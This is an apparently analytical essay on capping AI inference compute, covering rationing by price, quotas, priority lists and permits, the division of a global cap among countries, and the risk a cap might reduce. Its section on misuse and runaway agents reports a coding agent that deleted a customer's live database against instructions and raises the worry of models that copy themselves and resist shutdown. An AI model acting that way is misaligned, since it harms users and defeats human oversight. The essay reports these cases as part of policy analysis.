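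Anthropic seems to have protected its research more than its customers. In the half-year when it was limiting how much paying customers could use Claude, about two-thirds of its compute still went to training and internal work.

### Three users and three hours

Suppose a cap leaves three hours of chip time for tomorrow, and three users want two hours each. A clinic would use its first hour for urgent scans, worth $100 to it, and its second for routine ones, worth $40. A software company values its first hour at $80 and its second at $70. A student who makes cartoons values the first at $30 and the second at $5.

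| Method | Who gets the three hours | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Price, if everyone can pay what an hour is worth to them | Company 2, clinic 1 | $250 |
| Price, if the clinic can pay at most $25 an hour | Company 2, student 1 | $180 |
| First come, first served | Depends on who arrives first | $115 to $250, average $178 |
| Equal quotas that users can't sell | 1 each | $210 |
| Priority list: clinic, then company, then student | Clinic 2, company 1 | $220 |
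| Tradable permits, 1 each to start | Company 2, clinic 1 | $250 |

The queue figure assumes that every order of arrival is equally likely and that users take as much as they want when their turn comes.

Charging a price for capacity produces the highest total value only if users can afford to pay what the capacity is worth to them. If the clinic is too poor, the student's cartoons are served before its urgent scans. Permits avoid this problem because the clinic already has a permit for one hour and would not sell it for less than $100. The student would sell a permit to the company for between $30 and $70.

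### Price

Sellers gain most from rationing by price, because they collect the scarcity rent. Few developers would have to build anything new, since they already bill by the token. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sold slower processing at half price to customers who can wait up to a day. Such discounts let customers show how urgent their work is without an official having to ask.

Governments could give the clinic money to buy compute, and everyone else would still pay full price. Governments would have to decide who deserves the money, but a mistake would cost only the subsidy.

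The most likely abuse is that companies that own chips and also sell AI would favor their own products. Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers may do this when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer that one cloud company turns away can now look for new capacity elsewhere, but a cap would leave little or none to find, so regulators would need rules against refusing to serve rivals.

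### Queues and equal quotas

A queue favors people who can wait or have a machine wait for them. A company's software can resend a request every second until it gets through, but a nurse with patients to see can't keep trying. The time people lose by waiting benefits nobody, whereas charging a price would transfer that value to someone.

Equal quotas favor light users and people with little money. Countries have often accepted them for food in wartime, since everyone needs roughly the same amount. Demand for AI varies far more, and giving a student and a company of a thousand engineers the same quota would make no sense. A quota for each person would be more reasonable, but then the regulator would have to stop people from opening extra accounts or renting out their share.

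Someone also has to measure use correctly. Exame reports that in November Anthropic restored subscribers' allowances after finding faults that had deducted too much. Customers can forgive such errors or change suppliers, but if the allowance were a legal entitlement, they would need an appeals process.

### Official priority lists

Governments would almost certainly want hospitals, emergency services and defense served first, and many supporters of a cap would add safety research. The United States could already do part of this under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require suppliers to fill its priority orders ahead of others.

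The February 2021 Texas blackouts show how a priority list can fail. A winter storm shut down much of the state's power supply, and the grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand to save the rest of the grid. Utilities tried to spare hospitals and other critical sites. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days.

Texas generates much of its electricity from gas, but most of the gas producers and processors that federal investigators later surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of protected customers. Utilities cut power to some of them, so less gas reached power plants and the shortage got worse. Protection also applied to whole circuits, so empty office towers near a hospital could stay lit while families a few streets away had no heat. Some utilities had so few unprotected circuits left that they couldn't rotate the cuts, so the same neighborhoods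 stayed dark.

A priority list for AI could fail in similar ways. An official would think to list a hospital but might miss the small company whose software transcribes its doctors' notes using a model from Anthropic. If the official listed that company too, its work for other customers would also get priority unless somebody checked each request. Checking would be expensive and would mean reading medical notes.

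Labels would also be easy to abuse. A developer could describe much of its internal inference as safety research, and outsiders might struggle to dispute this, because testing a model for dangerous abilities and improving those abilities can involve much the same experiments. Defense users could refuse inspection.

A longer list also means larger cuts for everyone else. If a cap cuts total use by 20% and the list protects half of all use, the other half is cut by 40%. If the list protects 80%, the remaining 20% is cut entirely. I therefore think a list should cover only a few percent of use, with the permitted amount for each user set in advance.

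### Tradable permits

Under a permit system, the government caps total inference compute, gives away or auctions permits to use it, and lets holders trade them. A company that received free permits would gain even if it used none, because it could sell them, so the main political fight would be over the first allocation. Grandfathering, which divides permits in proportion to past use, would favor today's largest users.

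Running the system requires a registry, reliable meters and penalties larger than the price of a permit. Permit markets also attract fraud. Europol estimated in 2009 that criminals who traded European carbon permits had cost governments about €5 billion in unpaid value-added tax. A rich developer could also buy up permits to deprive its rivals of compute or to run one very large system, which is possible under any total cap.

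In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for inference. Large AI companies would receive free yearly allowances, measured in units of power such as one megawatt, to run models for consumers. They could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI computation would harm research. They mainly want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, with safety as a secondary concern.

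Each company's allowance would be:

allowance = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets the government favor or penalize a company, for example for using clean or dirty power. With the factor at 1, a company as efficient as the benchmark would receive enough allowances to cover its usual use. A company that needs 10% less power per FLOP could run about 11% more computation. If a company's use grew, its later allowances would grow too. The formula therefore limits wasteful computing more than total computing. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, but a treaty with a binding cap would have to fix the total first and shrink every company's share to fit.

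Their proof concerns a single company that chooses how many FLOP, x, to use in a year. More computation improves its model's performance, and each FLOP costs a. The company maximizes −x^(−k) − ax, where k describes how performance improves with computation. Without permits, the best choice is:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If each FLOP also requires a permit with price b, it becomes:

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

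The second amount is always smaller. For example, if k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company uses half as much.

The size of the company's allowance doesn't appear in the second formula because a company with a thousand spare permits still gives up b whenever it uses one instead of selling it. The reduction comes entirely from the price, which the model takes as given, so a tax of b per FLOP would have the same effect. A full model would solve for the price at which all companies together use exactly the permitted total. If a government issued too many permits, that price could be close to zero, as it was for European carbon permits in 2007, and use would hardly fall.

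The company in the model also has no customers and wants only better performance, so the proof doesn't show which users would lose access.

### Should governments fix the quantity or the price?

A cap fixes how much compute people use and lets the price move, while a tax does the reverse. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1, the output of each chip stays the same, and a government chooses between a cap at today's use and a tax that doubles the price.

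| Demand at unchanged prices | Use under the tax | Price under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Same as today | 2 times today's |
| Grows tenfold | 5 times today's | 10 times today's |

The two policies are identical if demand doubles, and very different if the forecast is wrong. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake costs less in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In a simple case where the relationships are straight lines:

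expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (v − h) ÷ (2v²)

Here v is how quickly the value of an extra unit to users falls as use grows, h is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises, and σ² measures the uncertainty about demand. A tax is better if v is larger than h, because users then lose a great deal when a cap is too tight, while some extra use does little additional harm. A cap is better if h is larger.

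Demand for AI is unusually hard to forecast, which makes σ² large and the choice important. It is harder to determine h. If danger jumps once total inference passes some level, h is very large near that level and a cap is the safer choice. But if nobody knows where that level is, expected harm rises more gradually, which weakens the case for a cap.

A tax would also have to be large to reduce chip use much. *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin to tax data centers' electricity at 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner of an H100 that ran all year would owe about $660, or 7% of the $9,000 the owner earns from the chip in the earlier example, and few owners would switch off a chip for that. Anthropic's serving costs are so small a share of its revenue that it could absorb even a tax that doubled them. As long as it has customers waiting, a moderate tax would mostly reduce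 its profit, and it would keep using its chips just as much.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* discusses a "token tax" on AI output sold to users. This tax would not cover internal inference and, like a cap on serving, would push chips toward developers' own research.

In a treaty, a tax would be easier to evade than a cap on chips. A government could collect the tax and return the money to its developers as research grants, and other governments would struggle to detect this. A cap could offer the tax's main advantage if regulators sold extra permits whenever the price reached an agreed ceiling, as California does in its carbon market. Users would then know the most they could have to pay, but total use could exceed the original cap.

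## How would a global cap be divided among countries?

The United States would get about three-quarters of a global cap if countries divided it in proportion to present capacity, and about 4% if they divided it by population. Dividing by capacity would leave most countries with almost nothing, while dividing by population would make American companies pay other countries for the right to run chips they already have. A mixture weighted heavily toward present capacity looks more promising, and EU governments have accepted a similar mixture for carbon permits.

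A total cap or a limit on chips would have to be divided among countries, but a per-system rate limit or a frontier-only cap would not, because it sets the same limit for every country. Aguirre would leave such details to a new international agency and its members, and countries that did not join would lose access to high-end hardware.

### Where AI compute is now

The United States is far ahead on every measure, but China's share ranges from 5% to 15% depending on what is counted.

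| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters in the country, mid-2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 5% (EU only) |
| Chips its companies own, end of 2025 | over 70% | just over 5% | no estimate |
| The power those chips can draw | no estimate | about 11% | about 5% |
| Chips its companies can use, including abroad | no estimate | about 14% | no estimate |

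The first row combines figures from Epoch AI with the EU share from a Federal Reserve note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025). The underlying data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The table published with the note, *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025), adds up to about 64% for the United States and 21% for China, so the first row could easily be off by ten points.

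The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The American figure covers only five companies, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's total. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published with a scenario about Europe's future in AI, China has about 11% of global AI computing capacity when it is measured in gigawatts but about 5% when it is measured in H100 equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. If a cap were divided by present capacity, China's share would therefore be about twice as large under a cap set in gigawatts as under one set in H100 equivalents.

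ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts every chip that Chinese companies can use, legally or not, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of that is in other countries. The remaining 1.8 million or so inside China is 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

A treaty would have to assign each chip to one country. ChinaTalk's largest single uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the American company Oracle. Its chips could count against Malaysia, China or the United States. Many data centers raise the same problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. The operators of another 36%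 could not be identified, and the list includes planned projects, so the true American share could be quite different.

Counting by location is probably the most practical choice, because inspectors visit buildings and the host country's law already applies there.

### Five formulas

| Formula | Principle | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Owners who invested legally should keep what they built | Rewards whoever built the most, however recently |
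| Equal shares per person | Everyone shares the danger, so everyone has an equal claim | Gives most permits to countries with few chips |
| Shares by GDP | Larger economies have more work for AI to do | Rich countries get more because they are rich |
| A minimum for every country | Every state needs some compute for its hospitals and government | Very small states get far more per person |
| Auctions | Nobody has a prior claim, so permits go to the highest bidder | Rich buyers win, and countries must agree on who gets the money |

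Grandfathering would require countries to agree on a base date, which could be hard because their shares change over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China's share of the performance in the paper's dataset fell from about 40% at the start of 2022 to about 15% in March 2025. The 2022 data are thin, so some of the fall may not be real, but China would have a strong reason to argue for 2022.

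Countries would also have to decide whether idle chips count. Haag cites Chinese press reports from early 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. Dividing the cap by installed chips rather than by use would give China credit for that idle capacity.

Smuggled chips are even harder to deal with when dividing the cap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. If the treaty counted them toward China's share, it would reward people who broke American export rules. If it didn't, China would have to shut them down or keep hiding them, and its government would have little reason to allow inspections.

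Guaranteeing each of the 193 members of the United Nations a minimum of 10,000 H100e would take 1.9 million, only about a tenth of the chips sold so far. But Tuvalu would get about one H100e per resident and India one for every 146,000 residents, so a minimum works best as a small addition to another formula.

An auction with its revenue split equally per person would have the same result as giving countries equal permits per person and letting them trade. In both cases the chips would go to whoever pays most, and everyone would receive an equal share of the price.

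### Dividing 20 million H100e

Suppose a treaty caps the world at 20 million H100e, the number sold by the end of 2025, and counts chips by location. In the example below, the United States has 75% of present capacity, China 10%, the EU 5% and India 1%. China's figure is between the estimates of 9% and 11%.

India's 1% is an assumption, since there seems to be no national total. Digital India, a government program, lists more than 38,000 chips in a subsidized public pool, which would be 0.2% of the world's stock if each equaled an H100. The government announced another 20,000 in February, according to OdishaTV's *India to add 20,000 GPUs* (2026), and private data centers have chips outside the pool.

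The population figures are the United Nations' estimates for 2025, and the GDP figures are the International Monetary Fund's, at market exchange rates. Allowances are in millions of H100e.

| | Population | GDP | Grandfathering (same as now) | Equal per person | By GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | $30.6 trillion | 15.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| China | 1.42 billion | $19.4 trillion | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
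| EU | 450 million | $21.1 trillion | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| India | 1.46 billion | $4.1 trillion | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Rest of the world | 4.56 billion | $42.0 trillion | 1.8 | 11.1 | 7.2 |

Grandfathering would hold every country at its current use. Under equal shares per person, the United States would have to cut its use by 94% or buy permits, while India could increase its use 18-fold. Under shares by GDP, the American cut would be 65%, and the EU would have the largest gain after the rest of the world combined. Europe 2031 treats a share of compute close to Europe's share of GDP as a reasonable long-term aim.

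The GDP column depends on how economists compare prices between countries. Adjusting for the lower cost of living in poorer countries would reduce the American allowance from 5.2 million to about 3 million and raise India's from 0.7 million to about 1.7 million.

If countries couldn't trade permits, dividing the cap by population or by GDP would cut world use sharply at first. American chips would sit idle while other countries held permits for chips they didn't have. On the first day, the world could run only 5.8 million H100e (29% of the cap) under equal shares per person and 10.2 million (51%) under shares by GDP.

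If countries could trade permits, all 20 million H100e could keep running, and the formula would affect only who paid whom. Suppose a permit for one H100e costs $3,000 a year, a third of what the chip in the earlier example earns. Under equal shares per person, American data centers would need to buy 14.2 million extra permits, costing about $42 billion a year. India would earn about $10 billion of that, China $4 billion, and the rest of the world $28 billion, or about $6 per person.

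The American bill for permits would be less than 6% of what the four largest cloud companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment this year. It would rise if permits became scarcer, reaching about $127 billion at $9,000 per permit. Under equal shares or shares by GDP, American companies would also be buying permits from China.

Even trade in chips is now sensitive in Washington. According to the think tank IFP, a recent American rule requires companies to certify that their chip exports to China won't reduce supply to customers in the United States.

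### What countries with little compute would want

Most countries have no AI data centers to protect. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI chips in the cloud data centers of only 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models. People elsewhere use AI through data centers abroad, so their governments would care less about their own allowance than about whether foreign companies would keep serving their residents.

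A cap would make foreign customers' access to AI less certain. If it forced a chatbot company in Virginia to turn away a fifth of its customers, the US government might press the company to turn away foreigners first. When Anthropic received an order in summer 2026 to block foreign nationals from its best models, customers abroad had no say.

A right to buy would address this. The treaty could require a country that cuts supply to cut it by no larger a percentage for foreign customers than for domestic ones. The North American Free Trade Agreement had a similar rule for energy. If Canada restricted its oil supply, it could not reduce the share available to American buyers below its recent level. The rule was unpopular in Canada, and the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 dropped it.

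Such a right would protect access but would not limit prices. Under grandfathering, an importing country would pay the higher prices caused by scarcity, and the scarcity rent would go mostly to companies in the United States.

Larger developing countries would probably also want a reserved share located within their borders. India rents out its public chips to start-ups and universities at 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The government's press office contrasts this with countries where a few corporations hold the advanced infrastructure (PIB, 2026). But Richardson and colleagues point out that a government may have less control than it expects over a local data center if an American company operates it.

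Brookings (2026) recommends that countries rely on several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let them switch. A cap would make this advice harder to follow because fewer suppliers would have spare capacity.

Countries that lack the electricity or engineers to use their permits could instead be paid, either by selling the permits each year or by taking a share of auction revenue. But a government short of cash might sell many years of permits at once for a low price, and its companies would then have to buy them back at a higher price. A treaty could limit sales to a year or two ahead.

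### Why a freeze would fix the present ranking

A freeze at today's capacity amounts to grandfathering. It would stop every country from building, but countries that have barely started would lose the most relative to what they have. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a one-gigawatt site for Reliance Industries in Gujarat, with an estimated 1.1 million H100e, more than five times India's assumed capacity in the example. It also includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, which Epoch AI very roughly estimates at 20 million H100e, as much as the whole cap.

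Even without a freeze, the ranking of countries might not change much. Europe 2031 expects the United States to have a little under 70% of AI compute in 2031, China about 15%, Europe about 5%, and all other countries about 11%. But 11% of the 370 gigawatts it forecasts worldwide would be about 41 gigawatts, more than the whole world had at the start of 2026. A freeze would prevent those countries' growth, even if that growth would never have moved them up the ranking.

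It is less clear whether China would benefit from a freeze. Chinese companies own a smaller share of the world's AI chips than they used to, according to Epoch AI. If their share kept falling, a freeze would protect China's position by stopping the United States from pulling further ahead. If it rises, as Europe 2031 predicts, a freeze would leave China's share several percentage points lower than it would otherwise be.

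Countries could soften a freeze by letting the cap grow slowly and giving all the growth to those with the least compute per person. If a cap of 20 million rose by 2 million a year, the American share would fall from 75% to 50% in five years without the US shutting down any chips. Total compute would be 50% larger by then, which many supporters of a cap would reject.

### The American limits of January 2025

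The United States has already tried to set chip limits country by country. In January 2025, its Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and about 20 other countries could buy almost none. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that all other countries, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", faced a national cap.

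The standard cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and a government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington. The cap didn't depend on population, so it came to one chip for every 180 people in Switzerland and one for every 29,000 in India.

Large cloud companies could build beyond the national caps if they won special approval. Approved American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the result as a system that dictated who could import chips, how many, and where the chips could go.

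The caps also did not cover much of the compute used for inference. Less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward them, according to Rhodium Group. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference because of its high memory bandwidth. A country at its limit could have kept buying H20s to serve customers.

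The countries in the middle tier objected quickly. The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, under caps, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Poland's government protested separately.

The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The same week, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

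Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have held. One country wrote them as an export rule, without the consent of the countries they limited. The complaints were as much about how countries were ranked as about the size of the caps, which suggests that a treaty should apply one published formula to every country, even if the resulting allowances are very unequal.

### What made carbon formulas acceptable

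Countries have argued for more than thirty years about how to divide the right to emit carbon dioxide. In 1991 the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued that everyone has an equal claim to the atmosphere, so emission rights should be allocated in proportion to population. Rich countries mostly preferred percentage cuts from their existing emissions, which is a form of grandfathering.

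The argument for equal shares is weaker for chips than for carbon emissions in one respect, because companies paid for their data centers, while nobody made the atmosphere. But a cap would create a limited set of rights to run chips in order to protect everyone, and chip owners don't obviously have a better claim to those rights than other people who share the danger.

In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a small British group, proposed a compromise called contraction and convergence. Each country would start from its present share and move in steps to an equal share per person by an agreed date. If compute were divided this way over ten years, the American share would fall from 75% to about 40% in five years and 4% in ten. A British royal commission endorsed the idea for carbon in 2000, but governments never adopted it worldwide.

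The EU did agree on a formula for dividing its carbon market's auctioned permits among member states. From 2013, it allocated 88% by past emissions, 10% to poorer members, and 2% to countries that had cut emissions early. Heavy emitters kept most of what they expected, and poorer members, several of which had threatened to block the package, got money they could count on. The EU's existing shared budget and courts made agreement easier.

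A similar split for compute might allocate 90% of the 20 million H100e by present capacity and 10% by population. The American allowance would fall 9%, from 15 million to 13.6 million. India's would rise from 200,000 to about 540,000, and the rest of the world's from 1.8 million to 2.7 million. China would gain only about 140,000, so an American government could tell its voters that little of the lost capacity had gone to its main rival.

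## What risk would a cap remove, and would that be worth the cost?

An inference cap would reduce risk mainly by limiting how many AI workers a developer could use to build better AI, and it would have to be very tight to do so. It would do less to reduce the risks from misuse and runaway agents, which need few chips. On common economic assumptions, a cap that cost 1% of output for five years would be worth it if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by an eighth of a percentage point. Researchers disagree about whether it would cut that chance at all, and some expect a cap to hold back safety work or make a later race faster.

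Supporters hope a cap would reduce four dangers. The table compares it with the two main alternatives.

| Danger | Total cap | Per-system limit | Monitoring of chips and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Helps only if it reaches developers' own agents | Limits the size of one linked team but not the number of teams | Could target research directly, but research code looks much like other code |
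| Models gain ability by computing longer | Weak, since a developer can spend its whole share on one question | Direct, if the limit is low | Workable when it takes a large cluster |
| Misuse | Raises the price, which stops the cheapest abuse first | Almost none | Strongest, but misses models that people run themselves |
| Unsupervised agents | Fewer of them | Stops only very large linked groups | Strongest, on chips that inspectors can see |

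### AI workers who build better AI

Every copy of a model that does research needs chips, so a limit on inference also limits how many copies can do research at once. That could slow the loop in which better models speed up research on the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

A cap on total inference might not affect the loop. In the earlier example, a developer with 100 chips used 34 to serve customers and 16 for internal inference. If it gave its own agents priority, a treaty could cut its inference by 68% before it had to switch off any of them.

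Aguirre's per-system limit would also allow a lot of automated work. If one person's work takes 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s, the range Restrepo uses, a system at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s could do the work of 100 to 100,000 people. A company could run many such systems as long as they didn't share results.

Less compute might not slow research much. Barnett's 2025 study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the first large training run, that were used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute reported in the paper that introduced it. A quarter of the improvements needed almost none, and about half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress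 dramatically.

The study is biased in both directions, because papers leave out failed experiments, so the advances took more computing power than reported, but researchers under a cap would have used their chips more carefully. The hardware behind a typical advance has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and a cap at that level might then start to matter.

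The study also measures only the computation that experiments used in the 36 cases. If agents do the research, an inference cap would limit the labor as well, and the study does not show how much that would matter.

### More computation per question

A model can often do better on a hard problem by reasoning for longer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88% when it used 172 times as much computation. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants work for hours on three problems at a time. Developers still make models more capable this way, as the longer reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1 shows.

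A per-system limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is too high to restrict the compute used on a single question. A system at that limit could do in 36 seconds what one H100 does in 1,000 hours. Barnett points out that if a dangerous ability requires a very large amount of extra inference, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

A cap would probably delay such abilities rather than prevent them. The cost of matching one of o3's scores fell about 750-fold in less than 18 months.

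### Misuse and runaway agents

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. An operation of this size needs very little of a large developer's computing capacity.

A total cap would raise the price of such work, which might make mass-produced scams unprofitable. A government that wants another country's secrets would readily pay double. Anthropic caught the attackers by monitoring how customers used its model, which would work equally well without a cap. Nobody can monitor people this way if they run an open-weight model on their own chips.

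Agents can also do damage that no one intended. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. A cap would reduce such accidents only by reducing the number of agents.

The more serious worry is a model that can rent computers, copy itself to them and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report by the research organization RAND that considers extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and notes that even these might fail. Chips that stop working unless they receive fresh permission, as Aguirre proposes, would help here even if the treaty set no limit on total use.

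### When does slowing down lower risk?

The economist Li Gan examines this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan's model has two kinds of danger. One builds up with every month that people run a model of a given ability, and the other comes with each step to a stronger model. A slower developer still takes the same steps but spends more months at each level. If compute is fixed, delay therefore helps only when safety researchers use the extra time well. One more month of delay, early in a pause, changes the total danger by:

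saving = m × A − w

Here A is the cumulative danger still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of that danger that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, which judges that an unrestricted developer needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. That probability corresponds to an A of 1.39. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, the first month of delay saves 0.117. By month 16 the saving is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

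One policy in the model puts all compute into safety research for a year and then follows the original development path 12 months late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

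An inference cap would resemble this policy only in taking chips away from customers. Its effect on risk would depend on where those chips went. Gan starts with 45% of compute serving customers, 50% on capability research and 5% on safety research. Suppose a treaty halves the compute used to serve customers. Gan's formulas imply that moving the freed chips to capability research would speed up AI progress by about 20%, while moving them to safety research would make safety knowledge grow about 67% faster. A treaty that limited only serving would leave this choice to the developer.

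These numbers illustrate the argument and are not estimates. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Gan set it so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, a figure that is also the AI Futures Project's judgment. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower than 75%, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

### Why Plan A would build more chips

The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown but would keep building data centers during it. Its case for more compute under a deal has three parts:

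- AI models could do much of the safety research, and running them takes chips.
- Developers could afford safer but less efficient methods. For example, two countries could ban models that reason in internal numbers people can't read, and use extra chips to recover the lost ability.
- Governments can guard chips more easily than ideas. If progress came from better algorithms, secret projects could copy them.

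One contributor to Plan A roughly estimates that a well-run ten-year slowdown on the Plan A model has a 95% chance of leading to a great future. He gives 50% to a uniform slowdown of the same length, enforced by harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% to no slowdown. These are one person's judgments, but if they are right, a blunt cap would achieve only about 40% of the improvement that Plan A would.

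The drawback of building more chips is compute overhang, a stock of chips that developers could suddenly use for AI if the agreement collapsed. Suppose a treaty freezes chip use for three years but the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. When the treaty ends, developers would have almost 18 times as much compute as it had allowed them to use. In Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, capability research could restart about four times as fast.

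A limit on making chips would avoid this, because there would be no idle chips to switch on. Even under a limit on use, companies would have little reason to buy chips they couldn't run. Governments might have a reason to, though, and Barnett warns that states could stockpile chips before a ban.

An overhang would not necessarily raise risk. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety, because the developer restarts with more compute and spends less time at the dangerous levels. That result assumes each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are disproportionately dangerous, the pause could raise risk.

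Growing compute also makes an agreement harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A's pause would last five years.

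Plan A proposes dealing with the overhang by putting American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Neither the United States nor China could defend its data centers there, so each would destroy its own if the deal broke down. This would require a great deal of trust from the governments involved, including those of Mongolia and Canada.

### What is a lower risk worth?

Economists have asked what society should pay to reduce the risk from AI, but not what a cap would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives the best-known answer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well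 the spending works.

A simple version of Jones's model multiplies three factors:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

With cautious inputs, the recommended spending on reducing the risk is 1.8% of GDP. These inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01 (a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level), a 1% risk, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. In the full model, which assumes that unlimited spending could remove half the risk, the recommended amount is 15.8% of GDP in the main case and averages more than 8% across many simulations. None of these results includes the benefit to future generations.

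The recommendation depends heavily on the risk. If the other inputs stay as in the main case, Jones's formula gives optimal spending of zero when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that even if the existential risk from AI is about 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. A cap would cost much less than that, but nobody claims it would remove the risk completely.

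Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation is not necessarily safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, faster progress can bring protective technology sooner and make societies rich enough to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and could be high. Slowing growth below that rate would reduce output and raise risk.

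This argument is strongest against a cap that slows everything. The result in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. It doesn't cover a treaty that slows dangerous AI while vaccines and computer security keep improving, although a cap on total inference might slow all three.

According to a forum *Summary* of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that an earlier version of the model ties danger to consumption, when technological growth is the more plausible cause. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the same early version, argues that fear of a rival can drive dangerous spending however rich a society becomes. If so, growth alone would not make a society safe, and a treaty between rivals would be more valuable.

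### The break-even

Suppose a cap lowers output by 1% for five years, for a total cost of 5% of one year's output. Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that the average person has 40 years left, each worth one year's output. Then:

required fall in probability = 1% × 5 ÷ 40 = 0.125 percentage points

That is one chance in 800. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Required fall in the chance of catastrophe |
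|---|---|
| None | 0.125 points |
| Output falls 7%, as when a cap halves AI use and AI is a tenth of the economy | 0.875 points |
| The cap lasts ten years | 0.25 points |
| Output stays 1% lower for 40 years | 1 point |
| A life is worth $10 million, or about 118 years of output per person | 0.04 points |
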